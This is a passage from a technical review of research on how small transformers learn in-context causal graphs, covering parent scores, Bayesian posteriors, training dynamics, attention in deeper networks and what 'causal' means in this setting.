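For a symmetric two-state kernel with second eigenvalue λ, and to the same approximation, the first step changes the gap between the diagonal and off-diagonal entries of W in proportion to λ times the variance, across candidates j, of the correlation between s_i and s_j. The gap therefore grows if the kernel tends to repeat values and becomes negative if it tends to switch them. In both cases W moves towards log π, up to constants that do not affect the attention. For λ = 0.8, the gap must eventually reach log 9, or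 about 2.2. Training on the different graphs thus stores the kernel in W, without storing any particular graph.

This theorem covers only the start of training. Wei and colleagues do not prove that gradient descent reaches the Bayesian solution.

### How close trained networks come

Wei and colleagues drew the rows of the kernel from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.1. They measured the parent-selection loss, the average negative log of the second layer's attention weight on the true parent. In a run with ten examples of ten tokens each, five token values and both layers trainable, the loss was 0.95 after 1,024 steps. The exact posterior scored 0.35, and uniform attention would score about 1.3. Training had closed less than half of the gap between uniform attention and the exact posterior, although the attention maps matched the true graphs well in the six prompts shown.

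Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the first layer. Three of its ten heads had not learned to copy from an example, so the second layer could use at most seven examples. The loss also penalises confident mistakes heavily, which could explain why it stayed high even though most of the choices looked right.

When Wei and colleagues fixed the first layer in its constructed form, the results were much closer to the optimum. They trained on between 1 and 20 examples, with 15 tokens per sequence and ten values, and tested each learned W with other numbers of examples. The losses mostly stayed close to the Bayesian losses and fell towards zero as the number of test examples increased. Networks trained on few examples generalised better, probably because a few examples leave the posterior uncertain, so the training loss depends on the exact sizes of the entries of W. With many examples,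 even a rough version of log π is usually enough to identify the right parent.

This test inserts the learned W into a sum over any number of examples, which is equivalent to adding or removing first-layer heads by hand. Without such changes, a network with L copying heads cannot use evidence from more than L examples.

Feder and Urbanke warn that similar losses do not establish that a network computes a posterior, because a different calculation could also produce them. Wei and colleagues therefore compared W with log π directly. Each column of W belongs to one value of the child, and adding a constant to a column raises the scores of all candidates equally, which leaves the attention unchanged. To remove the effect of such constants, they applied a softmax to each column of both matrices. For log π, this gives the probability of each parent value given the child's value, if all parent values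 were equally likely beforehand.

They then added up the absolute differences between the two matrices and divided by S, which gives a number between 0 and 2. With the first layer and the value matrix fixed, this error was below 0.05:

| Values (S) | What was trained | Column error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | W only | 0.035 |
| 20 | W only | 0.028 |
| 30 | W only | 0.047 |
| 50 | W only | 0.048 |
| 20 | W and the value matrix | 0.137 |

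The last run had half as many training steps as the other run with 20 values, which may explain part of its larger error. Still, the close match to log π depends on giving the network part of the solution.

The column softmax also hides errors in very small probabilities, because it turns both e^(−5) and e^(−40) into numbers near zero. The difference matters in the Bayesian calculation, where a single transition with probability e^(−40) practically rules out a candidate. Without the softmax, the largest discrepancies were at the rarest transitions, where the entries were still moving towards log π after tens of thousands of steps. A trained network may therefore give too little weight to the strongest evidence against a candidate.

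### Continuous tokens

Wei and colleagues also replace the discrete values with vectors of dimension D. A child is then a rotated and shrunken copy of its parent plus Gaussian noise:

x_i = ρ Aᵀ x_p(i) + √(1 − ρ²) η_i,

where A is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection) and ρ sets the strength of the dependence. Up to terms that are the same for every candidate, the log-likelihood of candidate j in one example is

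(ρ/(1 − ρ²)) · x_jᵀ A x_i − (ρ²/(2(1 − ρ²))) · ‖x_j‖².

The second layer's score has the form x_jᵀ W x_i. Setting W to a multiple of A reproduces the first term, but no W can produce the second, which depends only on the candidate's length. The second term corrects for long vectors that have a large product with x_i by chance. Wei and colleagues prove that this circuit therefore can't match the Bayesian posterior exactly. One-hot vectors avoid the problem because they all have length one, and an S × S table can represent any function of two discrete values.

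The missing term matters less as the number of examples grows. Over L examples, the first term favours the parent over an unrelated candidate by ρ²LD/(1 − ρ²) on average. The missing term differs between the two by a random amount of typical size ρ²√(LD)/(1 − ρ²), which is smaller by a factor of √(LD). For D = 10, this random difference is about 32 percent of the signal with one example and 7 percent with 20.

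The experiments fit this estimate. With ten-dimensional tokens, trained networks did noticeably worse than the Bayesian method when they had few examples and about as well when they had around 20. The theorem also applies only to this architecture. A feed-forward layer that added each vector's squared length to the copied record could supply the missing term.

### When only the lag varies

*Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) studied a more restricted problem, again with a fixed kernel. Each sequence has a single lag k from a small set such as {1, 2, 3}, and every token depends on the one k places before it. Because k determines the whole graph, a sequence of 128 tokens provides more than 120 observations about k, so the prompt needs no separate examples.

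The circuit has three layers. For each token, the first layer computes the transition probability under each lag and divides it by the sum over all lags. This share measures how well the lag explains the token. The second layer averages each lag's shares over the sequence. The third layer attends to the token at the lag with the highest average and uses it to predict the next token.

The circuit averages probabilities where the Bayesian method adds logarithms, so the two can weigh the same evidence differently. For example, with three possible lags and the kernel that repeats a value with probability 0.9, a token that matches only one lag's candidate puts that lag ahead of each of the others by 0.73 in probability. A token that matches two puts both ahead of the third by only 0.42. In log-likelihood, the lead is log 9 in both cases. D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion conjecture that the true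 lag still has the highest expected share. They prove this when there are only two lags or when the tokens at the candidate lags are independent. In their experiments, both the circuit and three-layer transformers trained from scratch performed as well as choosing the lag with the highest likelihood.

Two-layer transformers failed in their tests, but Wei and colleagues state that a small change to their own construction solves this task with two layers. A difference in the number of heads can explain both results. If first-layer head n copies the token n places back, the last position holds the list s_T, s_{T−1}, …, and the position k − 1 places before it holds the list s_{T−k+1}, s_{T−k}, …. Pairing entry i of the first list with entry i + 1 of the second matches each token with the one k places before it. Adding log π over these pairs gives the log-likelihood of lag k. This requires about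 one head per token, or more than a hundred for these sequences, while the failed networks had at most three heads per layer.

### When the kernel is unknown too

If the kernel also changed from prompt to prompt, the posterior would no longer separate by position. Evidence about one position's parent would affect the estimate of the kernel, and so the evidence about every other position's parent. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) considers a smaller problem of this kind, in which a transformer must choose between Markov chains of different orders without knowing their transition probabilities. The posterior includes a penalty for complexity, which favours the lowest order that explains the data. Wei and colleagues need no such penalty, because every candidate graph uses the same known kernel and gives each token after the first exactly one parent.

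Feder and Urbanke tested a harder combination, although the hidden structure in their task relates token values instead of positions. Each of 16 token labels stands for a pair of hidden values, and the two values follow separate Markov chains. Every sequence has a new assignment of labels to pairs and new transition probabilities. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer transformers lost 0.13 to 0.14 bits per token compared with a forecaster given both the assignment and the probabilities. A Bayesian forecaster that did not use the pair structure lost 0.12, so the transformers showed no measurable benefit from the structure. Eight-layer transformers with more training lost 0.040 bits, close to the 0.038 lost by a Bayesian forecaster that used it.

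## Ordinary transformers, and the sense in which the graph is causal

The theorem and most of the experiments so far concern networks whose parts stay separate. In ordinary transformers, which are also usually much deeper, the parent score might matter less, or its effects might be harder to see.

### A standard two-layer network

Nichani and colleagues also trained a standard two-layer transformer on the single-parent task, with S = 10, T = 20 and one head per layer. Each layer added its output to a vector of 30 numbers at each position. The model had a feed-forward layer with 30 hidden units between its two attention layers, and it represented tokens and positions with fixed random vectors instead of one-hot codes.

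The disentangled transformer starts with 30 entries per position and ends with 120, each with its own meaning. The ordinary transformer has to fit the same information into 30 dimensions, so its random codes overlap. The inner product of two different codes is typically about 0.18 in size, compared with about 1 for a code with itself. First-layer attention can also depend on the tokens, so it may vary between sequences. Nichani and colleagues averaged it over 1,024 sequences and found that the average approximately matched the table of parents. They show this as a plot without a score, so it can't be compared numerically with the 0.837 from the disentangled runs. The average could also hide individual sequences in which tokens attend to positions other than their parents.

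On the random graph, positions without a parent (roots) attended to the first token in the standard transformer, whereas in the reduced model they spread their attention almost evenly. Nichani and colleagues call the attention to the first token peculiar and do not explain it. It could make predictions worse, because with ten values the first token equals the last one in a tenth of all sequences, and every root would then count as a match. But a standard transformer copies a token's position code along with its value, so the second layer could learn to give low scores to records containing the code for position 1, which would keep the roots out of the average. The reduced model cannot do this because its records contain only values.

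Ordinary training also has to work with finite data. In an appendix, Nichani and colleagues sketch a version of their proof for N training sequences, which works if N is at least of order T_eff log T and stage two is a single large step on fresh data. Most of this requirement comes from the roots, whose scores must stay within about 1/√T_eff of zero. Ranking the parents first only requires the sampling error to stay below a constant, and by their bound about log² T sequences are enough for that.

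### Simple statistics come first

In 2024, Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer attention-only transformers on the chain task. Throughout training, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions and those of three fixed strategies: giving all values equal probability, using the token frequencies in the sequence, and using its transition frequencies. The network's predictions changed quickly from equal probabilities to token frequencies, stayed there during the plateau mentioned earlier, and then changed quickly to transition frequencies. One-layer transformers never made the second change.

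When each token depended on the two before it, networks with three heads per layer learned in four stages. They first gave every token equal probability, then predicted from token frequencies, then from transitions from one preceding token, and finally from transitions from both. Networks with a single head did not get past the third stage.

The plateau fits the account based on the parent score, in which the first layer gets no gradient until the second layer begins to favour matches.

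Token frequencies also seem to delay the final solution. Edelman and colleagues trained some networks only on kernels for which token frequencies predict the next token no better than equal probabilities do. These networks learned the transitions much faster and without a long plateau, even when tested on the original mix of kernels. A possible explanation comes from the minimal model, where the gradient for the positional weights is largest at the current token and declines quadratically with distance while the second layer is uniform. This model counts token frequencies by attending to the current token with a uniform second layer, so the early gradient pushes it towards that simpler strategy. When the frequencies are uninformative, this strong bias towards the current token disappears.

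### Which layer learns first

In Edelman and colleagues' minimal model, the second layer learns before the first. They saw signs of the same order in their transformers, but they describe that evidence as less clear.

*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* studies how a network with one attention layer and an output layer learns to recognise sequences that contain a particular target symbol. When gradient descent trained both layers together, the target symbol's output weight rose above those for other symbols before its attention weight did. The paper proves that the order of training matters. If training starts from uniform attention, takes one attention step and then trains only the output layer, it fails for at least one target symbol, whatever the initial output weights. Training succeeds if it takes one output step, then one attention step, and then trains the output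 layer further. The paper also cites Huang and colleagues (2025), who saw attention learn slowly at first when they trained all layers jointly on two other recognition tasks.

The output weights have to be learned before attention. If they are all equal, moving attention from one symbol to another leaves the prediction unchanged, so the attention gradient is exactly zero. If they differ but were set without using the target, the attention step partly reflects arbitrary differences between them.

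Nichani and colleagues train attention first and still succeed, because the upper part of their network is suitable for every graph from the start. In the recognition task, the output layer must identify the hidden symbol. The recognition result therefore supports the view that learning starts at the output, but it doesn't show which of two attention layers would learn first.

### Attention in deeper networks

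Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, compared one-layer and four-layer transformers on simulated time series of continuous values, with 50,000 to a million samples. Each variable depended on about three past values, its own or those of other variables. The transformers had feed-forward layers and four attention heads per layer, and learned to forecast the next values. Wang and colleagues picked the strongest candidate causes for each variable and calculated the F1 score of these choices against the true graph.

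They ranked the candidates by attention weights and, separately, by relevance scores, which measure how strongly each input affects the forecast through all layers. Relevance scores use the gradient of a trained network's output with respect to its inputs, whereas the parent score comes from the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention weights during training.

Attention gave much more accurate graphs in one-layer transformers than in deep ones, and these graphs agreed better with the relevance scores. In the deep transformers, attention revealed little about the structure. These networks had still learned the dependences, since their relevance scores recovered nonlinear and long-range structure more accurately than those of the shallow ones. On the simplest series, with ten variables and linear relations, the transformer's relevance scores reached an F1 score of 0.95.

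Wang and colleagues attribute the failure of attention to mixing. After the first layer, a position contains information from other positions, so attending to it may retrieve something that originated elsewhere. This happens even in the two-layer circuit for the causal-graph task, where the second layer attends from the last position to tokens whose parents match the query, although the last position is a root and has no parent in the graph. Only the first layer's attention shows the graph, because no earlier layer has mixed information between positions. The results from deep transformers are therefore consistent with the theorem, but they are a reason not to treat attention maps from later layers as graphs.

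Learning such dependences does not require a transformer either. Wang and colleagues note that their theory applies to any predictor that fits the data well enough, and a convolutional network did about as well as the deep transformer in many settings.

### Language models trained on text

Induction heads are common in language models, and Edelman and colleagues ask how far their findings extend to training on natural language. Their experiments and those of Nichani and colleagues use generated sequences, so they don't answer this question. Wang and colleagues tested a large pretrained model, Chronos-2, but it forecasts time series rather than text. Without further training, it recovered the graphs of new linear series imperfectly, and fine-tuning improved the recovery.

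The matching formula for the parent score suggests how to test the account on text. For each distance, one could count how often two tokens that far apart in a corpus match the current token and its successor, then adjust for how common the successor is. If the account is right, positional heads in the first layer should initially favour the distances with the highest adjusted counts.

A head that attends to the previous token would be weak evidence on its own, since copying that token is useful for many other purposes, such as recognising words that span several tokens. A temporary preference for a distance that scores well but turns out to be useless would be stronger evidence. Edelman and colleagues saw such a preference for odd distances in their chains. Text also has no fixed table of parents, because which earlier word matters depends on the text's content, so a pattern based only on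 position could capture at most an average.

### What "causal" refers to

"Causal" has more than one meaning in this literature. A causal mask only prevents a position from attending to later ones, whatever the data. In a causal graph, an arrow from j to i means that intervening to change the token at j, while holding all other possible causes fixed, changes the distribution of the token at i.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, distinguish causality within the model (how parts of the network's computation affect each other) from causality behind the data (the process that produced the data). They argue that the two coincide by design in the task of Nichani and colleagues. When the first layer attends from i to its parent, changing the parent's token changes the record at i. This dependence within the network matches the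 data because the experimenter's recipe also links tokens by position.

Wang and colleagues also intervened on their networks by shifting each input by one standard deviation. They found that the effect on the forecast correlated strongly with the relevance scores. This is evidence that the scores describe the network, but it isn't direct evidence about the system behind the data.

### Where the direction comes from

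Data alone often cannot determine the direction of an arrow. Suppose two tokens each take the values a and b equally often, and they agree with probability 0.9. An arrow from the first token to the second gives the same joint probabilities as an arrow from the second to the first. The two graphs differ only under intervention. If we set the second token to a, the first is a with probability 0.5 if the arrow runs from first to second, and 0.9 if it runs the other way. Nichani and colleagues assume that no arrow runs backward, and the causal mask builds the same assumption into the network.

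Even without this assumption, we could infer the direction from a kernel that runs in a circle, as a child's low score without the mask showed, but not from a kernel with only two values.

Mohammadpour and Franke removed order as a clue. Their sequences consist of triplets, each with a two-valued cause and two effects in random order. They trained transformers with only 4,051 parameters. Changing the cause shifted the networks' prediction for an effect by 0.56 in total variation distance, close to the true average of 0.60. Once the cause had appeared, changing the other effect shifted the prediction by no more than the networks' normal error. The networks had learned which variable makes the other two independent once it is known. But a chain from one effect through the cause to the other effect would produce the same probabilities, so the data do not show that the middle variable causes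 both.

### What claims about interventions require

The parent score measures dependence in observed data, not the effect of changing a token in the context on later tokens. The recipe draws the query independently of the other tokens, so the query and its answer resemble a small randomised experiment, but on an arrow whose location is already known. For every other arrow, the evidence is that two observed tokens are related in the same way as the query and its answer.

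For the recovered graph to support claims about interventions, the following would have to hold:

- Every arrow points from an earlier position to a later one.
- The sequence contains every common cause of its tokens. If a parent is missing, the highest score can fall on a sibling, and changing a sibling has no effect.
- Each token has at most one parent, and the kernels meet the conditions under which the parent has the highest score.
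- Changing one token leaves the kernel and all other arrows as they were.

The first three conditions concern finding the right graph, and the last concerns using it. We cannot confirm the last condition by observation alone, because it is about what would happen if someone intervened.

Wang and colleagues prove a related result for time series. A past value is a direct cause exactly when changing it, with all other past values fixed, changes the forecast distribution. They assume that there are no simultaneous effects and that the window is long enough to include every cause. Hidden influences are allowed only if they are independent of the non-causes, given the direct causes. They also assume faithfulness, which means that no arrow goes undetected because effects cancel exactly. Their criterion resembles Granger causality, in which one series causes another if its past improves forecasts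 of the other beyond what the other's own past allows. Wang and colleagues stress that predictive dependence reveals causes only because of the assumptions about the underlying system.

This criterion would handle the XOR rule from the discussion of several parents if applied to discrete tokens. With all other tokens fixed, the current token depends on both of its parents but not on the token three positions back. But on the task of Nichani and colleagues, the criterion would count far too many tokens as causes. Since the kernel is unknown, almost every token in the context provides evidence about it and so affects the forecast. The conditions exclude hidden influences like the kernel. The parent score avoids this problem because it measures dependence separately under each kernel.

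Wang and colleagues also tested their method with hidden variables:

| Hidden variables | True arrows between visible variables | Share of selected arrows that are true | Share of true arrows found | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 23 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 13 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

They conclude that transformers tend to learn spurious links when variables are hidden. A simpler explanation fits the results: the method always selects three causes for each of the ten visible variables, or 30 arrows in total. (The counts of true arrows in the table are calculated from this total and the published accuracy.) The method found every true arrow in all four cases, but hiding more variables left fewer true arrows to include among the 30. The falling F1 score is therefore not evidence that hidden variables caused the network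 to learn spurious links.

### Is "causal" the right word?

The word "causal" is accurate in the simulated task, because changing a parent and rerunning the experimenter's procedure would change the child's distribution. The listed conditions also hold by construction, except for any kernel restrictions that a particular experiment relaxes.

The graph also provides information that a table of dependences lacks. Suppose a kernel repeats the parent's value with probability 0.9. If we observe that one of two siblings is a, the other is a with probability 0.82. If we instead set the first sibling to a, the probability for the other stays at 0.5. The siblings are dependent in the data, and only the graph shows that neither affects the other.

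The main objection to calling the graph causal is that the experimenter supplies most of what makes it so. The order is known, every variable is observed and the kernel is shared, which removes the usual difficulties in telling causation from dependence. "Causal" describes how the data were generated. Chow and Liu used the more modest name "dependence tree" for the same kind of structure, and that name fits better here because the gradient detects dependence.

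For text, the more modest name is safer. Mohammadpour and Franke argue that the next word may depend on hidden variables for which earlier words are only indirect evidence. A writer's intention, for instance, can influence many words without any of them causing another. The direction of the arrows is also doubtful. In English, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows, but in a graph restricted to forward arrows, the arrow has to run from the article to the noun. Such a graph can predict text well and still be wrong about interventions. It implies that changing the article would change the noun, when in fact a writer changes "an" to "a" because they have replaced "apple" with "pear".
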